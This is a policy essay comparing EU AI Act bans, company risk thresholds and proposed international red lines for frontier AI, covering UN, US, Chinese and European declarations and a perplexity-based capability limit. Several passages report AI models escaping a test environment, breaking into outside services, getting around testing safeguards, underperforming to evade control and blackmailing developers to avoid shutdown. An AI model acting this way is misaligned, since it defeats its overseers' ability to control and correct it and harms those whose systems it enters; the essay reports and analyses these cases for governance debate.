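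Models might not have crossed a red line defined by behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). But that finding dates from January or earlier, and later models are more capable.

There is stronger evidence that the red line on cyberattacks has been crossed. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026, and in September the company released Astra after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. It is debatable whether the July attack caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", but a model rated Critical almost certainly has the ability that the Beijing signatories wanted to forbid. OpenAI restricted its most powerful cyber tools, which might satisfy a rule about behaviour but not one about ability.

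Campaigners can reply that a limit is still worth having after someone has exceeded it, and that these cases make an agreement more urgent. That is reasonable, but the agreement would need to specify what happens to models that already exceed its limits. If governments exempted every model on sale when the agreement took effect, developers would have a reason to release their most dangerous systems beforehand.

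## Have governments agreed on any international red lines?

As of early December 2026, governments had not reached a binding international agreement on anything that frontier AI must never do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines had asked for one by the end of the year. On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging the Security Council to work towards a framework for managing AI risks and agree on common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

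Governments have made many weaker statements. Those that come closest to naming a red line mostly predate 2026 and restrict uses of AI, such as social scoring or launching nuclear weapons. The declarations of autumn 2026 cover testing, incident reporting and ways to shut down the most capable models, but none of them limits what a model may be able to do.

### Uses that governments have already rejected

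In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics. Under the recommendation, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The member states endorsed these two limits more than two years before the EU adopted its AI Act.

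The recommendation is not binding, and it contains no test for distinguishing mass surveillance from ordinary policing. A government could therefore endorse it and still keep cameras on every street corner. The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the recommendation was adopted.

Also in 2021, a report by the UN's human rights office recommended banning AI applications that "cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law". Hickok and colleagues write that the report became a foundation for groups campaigning for red lines. Like the EU's appeal to fundamental rights, the recommendation gives a reason why a use might be unacceptable but leaves each state to decide which systems fail the test.

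The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The convention requires each party to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it doesn't list any prohibited practices itself, so two parties could reach opposite conclusions about the same use.

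### Nuclear command

The clearest limit that American and Chinese leaders have both endorsed is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House.

This was probably one of the easiest red lines to agree on, since neither government wanted a machine to start a war on its behalf. It is also narrow, covering the decision to launch but not the software that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response. A president with a few minutes to react might follow the software's advice, and a human would still formally have made the decision. The two leaders did not provide for inspections, and a joint affirmation does not bind their successors as a treaty would.

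Guterres told the Security Council that integrating AI with nuclear command, control and communication systems would be a recipe for catastrophe, and that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### The stalled talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, since 2014. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 Guterres called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", and in 2023 he asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In late November 2026 he was still calling on them to start negotiating one.

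Hickok and colleagues are more hopeful, writing that the expert group in charge of the talks continues to advance towards a legally binding instrument. The UN General Assembly has also passed non-binding resolutions stressing that international law applies to military AI. But the expert group works by consensus, so one military power can block an agreement.

States also have to decide what a ban would cover. The expert group is discussing a prohibition on autonomous weapons that do not comply with international humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit all "weapons that can take lives without human involvement". An autonomous drone that reliably recognised enemy soldiers might be legal under the first ban but would be illegal under the second. The narrower ban would be easier for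 armies to accept, but it would permit more weapons as the technology improved.

Meanwhile, armies seem to be using these weapons. In *HRC63*, a speech to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September, High Commissioner Türk (2026) cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August. Türk added that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons in the field. A ban will be harder to negotiate once several armies rely on them.

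### The UN's new AI bodies and Türk's red lines

The UN now has two bodies devoted to AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every country, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is supposed to give all governments the same evidence. It released a preliminary report at the Geneva meeting that documented human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Guterres also announced initiatives there, including a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI.

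Neither body has banned anything, but both may still help, because governments that disagree about the facts are unlikely to agree on a limit, and many countries have no laboratory that can test a frontier model.

High Commissioner Türk went further in the September speech, sharing the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity and asking for "agreed red lines" as a minimum, along with independent verification. Raja (2026), in *Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief*, reported that Türk also planned to write to AI companies to urge them to do what they could to reduce the risks.

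The speech did not list any red lines for AI models, but Türk hinted at two when he described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, as "AI that is too powerful". Testers can recognise both behaviours more easily than they can tell whether a system has "unduly" increased its power, as the Beijing statement puts it. By Türk's standard, the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July were too powerful. He did not say what should happen to such models.

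Türk addressed the appeal to countries that host AI and those in its supply chain, rather than to all UN members. This is practical because few countries besides the United States and China train leading models, make advanced chips or build the machines that make them. But the countries that do also have the most to lose from a limit.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, set out their positions at a Security Council meeting that France convened on 23 September. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, told the council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and cooperation, equal attention to development and security, and AI that benefits humanity. 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported both speeches for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency,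 in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summed up the exchange as an American rejection of international controls and a Chinese call for shared governance. The two positions do differ, but Fu's speech, as 尚 and 谭 reported it, did not name any ability that a model must not have or any use that all states should ban. A government can sincerely support global governance and still oppose a specific limit that would slow its own companies.

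Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, wanted humans to keep control of AI, but said each state should decide on those controls itself. This would leave little room for international inspectors. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the council can't impose a red line that any of them opposes.

### Declarations without limits

Many smaller countries want to do more. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), citing AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).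 A day later, 21 countries and the European Commission supported it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The leaders asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Mandatory testing would be a big step in countries where it is voluntary, but it isn't a red line until someone decides which test results a model must not produce.

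On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is unrelated to the campaign to ban superintelligence, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. It is not an international agreement, but it covers several of the companies whose models an international red line would restrict.

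*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees all three. The accord's closest provision to a prohibition is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. It doesn't set a level of danger at which a company has to stop.

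Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors can then test whether a company's controls work as intended, but they will have no shared limit for judging the remaining risk.

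French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories. Companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

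The most concrete promise in the Paris Call is that developers will install fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. This resembles the "termination principle" on the Global Call's list of examples but is weaker because it excludes models beyond a developer's control, such as copies that other people have downloaded. It also doesn't specify when a developer has to shut a model down.

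Other promises are looser. The sentence on independent testing uses "appropriate" twice. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which requires little in a country that has none. Ministers meeting in Seoul in 2024 planned to identify shared thresholds for severe risks. The Paris Call cites the companies' Seoul commitments but contains no thresholds.

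Governments could still build on the Paris call. The signatories want common methods for evaluating models and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. If two countries measure a model's hacking ability in the same way, they can at least debate where to set the limit. The list of priorities in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification, but the word doesn't appear in the version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

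The day after the Paris Call, dozens of countries signed a separate declaration on AI and children, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). They signed it at the Paris Peace Forum, where there was also a demand that children never be exposed to untested models. Governments may find such limits easier to accept because protecting children puts them at little disadvantage in competing with one another.

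Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. In September, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit's Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. They urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

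At the close, Guterres requested a framework with credible and independent oversight. It would be due in late 2027, almost a year after the Global Call's deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to deliver it.

### What company leaders have proposed

Some of the most specific proposals have come from AI companies, which would themselves be bound by the rules. At the September meeting of the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also proposed evaluation and verification systems for states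 to use. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members from developing biological weapons by any means, so a new ban would add little unless it also covered what AI developers must do to prevent misuse, or provided for the inspections that the convention lacks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the same meeting that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI. Under licensing, a regulator rather than the company would judge the evidence of safety.

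In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and give the government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. The power to block training would go further than the ban on release that New York dropped from its RAISE Act, because a regulator could act before a dangerous model existed.

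On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. The two wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

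The yardstick they suggested, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Testers record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next, and calculate over all *N* tokens:

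perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p* )

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. In a hypothetical example, companies might agree not to go below 6 on a chosen set of texts until they had demonstrated certain safeguards, and then set the next minimum at 5.

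Perplexity has some advantages. It is a single number that takes little computation, and it reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. It also measures more than skill with language, since the last line of a proof is much easier to predict for a model that can follow the argument.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

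These objections are serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the perplexity floor could keep improving its model this way and stay within the limit. It might also deliberately make the model worse at predicting the chosen texts while preserving its other skills. OpenAI had already paused some of its reinforcement learning in August because of security concerns, so a limit that encouraged more of it could make matters worse. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures, especially for deciding which models to examine more closely.

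### Limiting a model or limiting its use

A limit on perplexity differs from a ban on a use. Under a ban on social scoring, a city may not score its residents with any system, however simple. A perplexity limit would not affect that city if its software was primitive, but it would stop a company from building a sufficiently powerful model, even one intended only for medical research.

Bans on uses and limits on models also need different kinds of enforcement. Authorities enforcing a ban on a use have to find out what many thousands of organisations do with AI. For a limit on models, they need to watch only the few companies able to train the most powerful ones, but they have to do it during training, when the evidence is on the companies' own computers.

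OpenAI's limits would work more like the thresholds companies promised in Seoul than like red lines, because a company could go beyond each one if it showed adequate safeguards. The main difference from the Seoul thresholds is that competitors would share the same limits, which would reduce the pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. For example, an established company might welcome expensive tests and paperwork that a new competitor can't afford.

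The suspicion is reasonable whenever a company drafts rules for its own industry. The dispute over perplexity also shows that the details can favor some companies over others, because a limit on text prediction would constrain a company less if it relied more on reinforcement learning. But parts of Amodei's plan could work against Anthropic. The government could block Anthropic's training runs, and the waiting period would hurt the leading company most, since its rivals could use those months to catch up. The rules wouldn't apply to start-ups that don't train frontier models, although start-ups that hoped to train them would face higher costs.

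Sacks's preferred alternative, the White House Accord, gives the companies more influence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks praised the accord as a case of companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". Under the accord, the companies meet to set their own safety standards and choose their own auditors. Lawmakers worried about regulatory capture could instead have independent experts write the tests and set the limits, and exempt smaller developers.

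## Do the three approaches mean the same thing by unacceptable?

The three approaches mean different things. In the EU's list of bans, "unacceptable" describes a use of an AI system. In the companies' Seoul commitments, "intolerable" describes the risk that remains after a developer adds safeguards to a model. A red line may concern a use, a behaviour or an ability, and its supporters want it to hold whatever the benefits of crossing it.

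The table compares the three approaches on five questions. The EU column covers only the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, because the Act's separate rules on systemic risk work much more like the Seoul thresholds.

| | EU bans | Seoul thresholds | Proposed red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is judged?** | A practice | A model, together with its safeguards | A use, a behaviour, an ability or a whole class of system |
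| **Does probability count?** | Mostly no, but two bans require harm that is at least reasonably likely | In principle yes, though most companies measure capability instead | Not in the rule itself, though developers may have to show that a breach is very unlikely |
| **Can safeguards make it acceptable?** | Mostly no, but they can for image generators and some chatbots | Yes | Not if the line forbids an ability, but reliable refusal can satisfy a limit on behaviour |
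| **Do benefits count?** | Rarely, except when police seek permission for live face recognition | Not once a company judges a risk intolerable | No |
| **What kind of harm matters?** | Violations of rights, and sometimes injury or financial loss | Mainly mass casualties and huge economic losses | Catastrophe and loss of control, but also surveillance and social scoring |

These differences partly reflect where the ideas came from. Jackson and colleagues trace red lines to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines ban these weapons however well a government might manage the danger. The Seoul thresholds owe more to safety engineering. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this field distinguishes the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains afterwards. An engineer can accept a very dangerous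 process if the remaining risk is small enough.

The EU bans rest on a legal presumption that the banned practices harm people's rights. García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, describes this presumption as irrebuttable, meaning that a company can't escape a ban by proving that its own system does no such harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly describes the Act's risk levels as the result of an abstract assessment that lawmakers carried out in advance. So a regulator may not have to estimate the likelihood of harm in a particular case, even though lawmakers had risk in mind when they wrote the bans.

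The European Commission has given two different reasons for the bans. In its guidelines, it says the practices violate rights by their nature. But in its announcement of the guidelines, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), it calls them unacceptable "due to their potential risks to European values and fundamental rights". If the problem is a risk, better technology might remove it. García Majado expects that lawmakers could one day permit a banned practice if technical progress made it compatible with people's rights.

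Benefits also matter more than they appear to in the table, because someone has to weigh them when choosing what to forbid. EU lawmakers weighed them when they rejected stricter bans that Parliament had proposed, and a company can weigh them when it sets its threshold. Diplomats negotiating a red line would presumably weigh them too. The approaches differ mainly in whether anyone may weigh the benefits again later.

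### Police, weapon makers and a security service

Suppose police put cameras outside a stadium to find a man wanted for armed robbery, and software compares every visitor's face with his photograph. The AI Act forbids this by default, though a court could authorise it. The Seoul thresholds don't apply to ordinary face-matching software.

It is harder to say whether the stadium search would cross a red line. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists mass surveillance as an example of a forbidden use. The police would scan thousands of people to find one, and governments have not agreed on a definition that would settle whether this counts. According to García Majado, the European Parliament proposed banning live biometric identification in every setting, without exceptions, but the amendment failed. García Majado also asks why the final ban covers only the police, when a private company's cameras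 can make people feel just as watched. Other laws sometimes restrict private companies. Spain's data protection authority, for example, penalised the supermarket chain Mercadona for using face recognition to keep out people whom courts had barred from its shops.

The weapon maker's case is almost the reverse. No ban in Article 5 covers a model that would substantially raise a beginner's chance of producing a dangerous pathogen. The EU's rules on systemic risk and the Seoul thresholds do cover such a model, but both allow its developer to release it with good enough safeguards.

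The Beijing statement's red line on weapons forbids AI systems from substantially increasing people's ability to design them. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but always refuses to arguably doesn't increase anyone's ability. If refusals never failed, both this red line and a company's threshold might therefore permit the model. Much of the disagreement about this case is about how well safeguards work.

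A state security service could use AI to track the movements of everyone in the country. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, and company thresholds don't address this danger either. Microsoft's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, covers capabilities that pose a risk "to national security or public safety". That wording treats the state's security as something to protect, so it would be an odd basis for objecting to the state's own security service. Anthropic did refuse to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance, but it did so through a contract restriction rather than a threshold in a safety framework.

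The proposed red lines and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation both plainly condemn such surveillance. The red lines approach gives the clearest answer of the three, but it can't be enforced because neither the proposals nor the recommendation is binding.

European companies may also sell systems for practices banned in the EU to foreign security services. Parliament tried to ban these exports, arguing that what is unacceptable in the EU should be unacceptable elsewhere, but García Majado reports that this amendment failed too. Before the Act, the French firm Idemia sold face recognition to Shanghai's Public Security Bureau, and the Dutch firm Noldus sold software that analyses facial expressions to China's Ministry of Public Security. The Act would not prevent similar sales today, provided nobody uses the results in the EU. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the practices are wrong in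 themselves, though there may be good commercial or diplomatic reasons for it.

### Does the EU target rights and everyone else catastrophe?

People often say that the EU protects rights while companies and scientists worry about catastrophe, and a good deal of evidence supports this. The AI Act cites dignity, equality and the Charter of Fundamental Rights to justify its bans. Raman and colleagues found that early frameworks from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic covered largely the same risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. An employer who secretly tracked workers' emotions would break EU law but would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries.

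The summary is much less accurate for some of the EU bans. García Majado divides the bans into absolute and conditional prohibitions. The bans on predicting crime from personality, scraping faces, reading emotions at work and sorting people by sensitive traits are absolute, meaning they apply regardless of the results. The others depend on an effect or a purpose, so officials applying the ban on manipulation, for instance, have to assess a risk.

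The 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material make the distinction even less clear. According to a European Parliament press release, the bans exempt systems with adequate safeguards, much as the Seoul commitments do. Yet in the same release Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers responsible, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps".

Red-line proposals combine the two concerns. The Global Call's examples include both social scoring and AI systems that copy themselves. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says red lines should protect humanity's "survival, security, and liberty". It also mentions a Brazilian bill, not yet law at the time, that would ban both social scoring and autonomous weapons. The Berkeley researchers' definition of intolerable risk is broad enough to include inequality and discrimination. The EU also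 regulates catastrophic risks, in its rules on general-purpose models.

The summary fits a comparison between the original EU bans and the companies' frameworks, but not one that includes red lines. Lawmakers can use bans or thresholds for either kind of harm, but the summary encourages readers to assume that rights always call for bans and catastrophes for thresholds. The EU permits an image generator that could violate someone's rights if its filters are good enough, while campaigners against superintelligence want to ban a whole class of system because of the catastrophe it might cause.

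### Present injustice and future disaster

AI safety and AI ethics researchers criticise each other's priorities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the safety researchers as mainly concerned with control and the ethics researchers as mainly concerned with justice. The ethics researchers' criticism, which the paper calls the "Distraction Argument", is that attention to unlikely disasters takes money, talent and political effort away from harms that are already happening, especially to marginalised people.

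Someone wrongly accused of fraud because of an algorithm this year has a strong claim to attention, because the harm has already happened, is documented and could be stopped by a government now. Talking only about superintelligence may make it easier for a politician to avoid confronting the agency responsible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found little support for the claim that this distraction has occurred. Internet searches suggested that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and organisations working on it were still receiving funding. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. But Biden's successor rescinded the order in January 2025, the month the paper appeared, so it is no longer good evidence that governments can attend to both existential risk and these harms. Search figures also reflect public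 interest, which may differ from what regulators spend their time on.

Raman and colleagues make a narrower criticism that holds despite these findings. They worry that thresholds for advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities sideline the dangers of today's models, and with them the industry's responsibility for gradual harms such as large-scale discrimination. A company's model could pass every test in such a framework and still help banks discriminate against millions of people. OpenAI says other safety measures deal with lesser harms. This division is reasonable if those measures are equally demanding, but the Seoul commitments don't require them to be.

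The opposite complaint is that a list of rights violations leaves out the worst possible harms. An engineered pandemic could kill more people than every practice in Article 5 combined, and acting only once there are victims would be too late to prevent it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the situation to the climate negotiations of the 1990s, when small island states argued for action before the science was settled. It argues that the alarm among AI experts is enough to invoke the precautionary principle in international law, which applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

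The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Someone who applied it to AI could support mandatory testing and still oppose a ban. Expert alarm is also weaker evidence of a risk than a demonstrated mechanism for the harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if the leading arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe turn out to be weak, immediate harms from AI, and problems such as poverty, become relatively more important.

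A list based on rights can still include catastrophes, however. The EU's Charter begins with dignity and the right to life, which a pandemic violates on an enormous scale. Article 5 omits weapons because lawmakers chose to deal with them elsewhere. Some work also serves both ethics and safety. *Mind the Gap!* points out that ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who study a model's inner workings are tackling much the same problem. Other measures help only one side. For example, removing biased material from a model's training data may do little to keep the model under human control.

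### When should the worst case decide?

A principle for deciding when a possible disaster justifies giving up large benefits would make the argument about priorities easier to settle. One candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. It does not require probabilities, which makes it attractive for a technology whose dangers nobody can measure well.

Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule, though. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 depending on circumstances, while another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. If the favourable circumstances were 99% likely, the first option would yield about 7 on average and the second 14.9, so following the rule would mean giving up more than half the expected gain to avoid a 1% chance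 of getting 5 instead of 6.

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions. Three come from John Rawls, who used them to argue about which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Gardiner added the fourth, that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate would be extremely insecure.
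- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. A family pays a premium it will hardly miss to protect itself against a loss that could ruin it.

The economist Jonathan Aldred, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, interprets "unacceptable" outcomes in Gardiner's conditions as those so bad that no potential gain could outweigh them. Article 5 mostly names practices rather than outcomes, and the injuries and financial losses covered by its conditional bans are serious but too limited to meet this standard. Company frameworks name large disasters, but a death toll alone isn't enough to meet it either. Countries accept road traffic, which kills thousands of people, because they value being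 able to travel.

The red lines on weapons of mass destruction and loss of control come closest to treating unacceptable harm as irreparable harm. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down might do damage that no one could reverse or compensate for. The red line on social scoring does not meet that standard, although campaigners put it on the same list.

The condition about gains is harder to meet in the case of AI. Forbidding a model to copy itself without permission would take very little away from its users. But a ban on superintelligence might delay cures for common diseases, which matter a great deal to the people who expect them. The worst case under the cautious option must also be tolerable. If a ban merely moved the work to less careful developers, as Anthropic feared when it dropped its promise to pause, the worst case might be no better than without a ban.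 Gardiner's principle therefore gives more support to narrow red lines that every leading developer observes than to sweeping ones that only some do.

The Seoul thresholds fit the condition about likelihoods badly. A company that can estimate the remaining risk reliably enough to compare it with a threshold does not need maximin. If it can't, it has little basis for announcing that the risk is tolerable, and Gardiner's principle might require it to stop. Most companies fall between these two cases because they have some evidence about a model's abilities but much less about who will misuse them.

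The realism requirement keeps people from banning things because of disasters that are merely imaginable. Henry Shue calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement", as fellow philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes. A realistic outcome need not be likely, but there must be scientific reasons to take it seriously. AI help with biological weapons probably qualifies, since people have built such weapons before. Loss of control over AI is more disputed, although the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July make at least the early steps look more realistic.

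Other philosophers doubt that Gardiner's principle is needed. Greg Bognar argues that a regulator without reliable probabilities could reach the same decisions by treating all the outcomes as equally likely and choosing the option with the best average result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this creates an illusion of control, because ignorance about an AI disaster is not evidence that its chance is 50%. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few separate precautionary practices match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single rule.

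*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a compromise that may suit AI better. It bases precaution on an aversion to risk rather than a dislike of unknown probabilities, and lets people give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. A government could then restrict a dangerous model and still take into account the medical research that would be lost.

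### Harms that are already certain

Gardiner's principle has a condition that likelihoods are unknown, so it isn't meant for rights violations that are already happening, and isn't needed to judge them. A security service that tracks a whole population, for example, fails that condition because it invades people's privacy every day. A regulator who reserved "unacceptable" for outcomes that meet all four conditions would have to drop nearly everything on the EU's list.

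According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government may restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others if the harm is severe, probable and imposed without consent, and the restriction is proportionate. Precaution extends this reasoning to harms whose size or likelihood nobody knows. The ordinary case for preventing harm is enough to justify the ban on scraping faces, because a company that scrapes faces has already taken the pictures without asking.

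Some effects on rights are less certain, such as how many people will stay away from a demonstration because of cameras. The philosopher Simon Caney, writing about climate change, argues that human rights are too fundamental to be given less weight because a violation is uncertain. On this view, if an action might plausibly violate them and an alternative would not, people should choose the alternative, however small the chance of a violation. This reasoning works well for emotion recognition in offices, since employers can manage without it and nobody's rights suffer if they don't use it.

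Caney's argument is much less decisive when police are searching for an abducted child. Scanning a crowd intrudes on everyone in it, but refusing to scan might leave the child with the kidnapper, so either choice could violate someone's rights.

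## Who decides which AI risks are unacceptable, and who should?

Setting and enforcing a limit on an AI risk takes four decisions: which harm to prevent, where to set the limit, whether a particular system has crossed it, and whether to stop that system. One company might make all four, or several institutions might share them. For example, a parliament might pass a law that names helping someone make a biological weapon as a harm to prevent. A standards body might then set the limit, for instance that an AI model may not raise a beginner's chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. An outside laboratory might test whether a model exceeds that limit, and a regulator might block the release of one that does.

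| | EU bans | EU systemic-risk rules | Company frameworks | Proposed international red lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naming the harm** | Parliament and the Council | Parliament and the Council, with details in the code of practice | The company | Governments, drawing on scientists' proposals |
| **Setting the limit** | Parliament and the Council | The developer | The company | Governments, perhaps with a technical body |
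| **Judging whether a system has crossed it** | National authorities or the Commission, and ultimately the courts | The developer first, then the Commission | The company, sometimes with outside testers | Not settled |
| **Ordering a stop** | National authorities or the Commission | The developer or the Commission | The company's leaders | Not settled |

The EU bans leave the least to companies. Even the European Commission, which reviews the list every year, can only propose changes to it.

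In the EU's rules on systemic risk, lawmakers have named the harms but left each developer to set its own limits. It can therefore be true both that the EU regulates catastrophic AI risk and that companies decide how much of that risk to take.

Campaigners for international red lines have focused mostly on naming harms, and governments have not agreed on who would decide whether a line has been crossed or who would order a stop.

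### What experts think

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures, including a red line on risk or capability set by a third party such as a regulator or standards body. Companies would have to be ready to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed it. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would effectively reduce the risk, depending on whether they were asked about critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction or discrimination.

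This is good evidence that experts see value in outside limits, but it does not show that they prefer them to limits set by companies, because the survey did not offer that choice. Respondents also had to assume three things that sceptics doubt: that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. In their written comments, several experts questioned whether competing companies would halt development. Others thought that thresholds would be hard to define for harms such as discrimination.

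Three-quarters of the 303 people the researchers invited did not take part. About 80% of those who did worked in universities or non-profits, and only six worked in industry. The lead author works for the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the statement against superintelligence.

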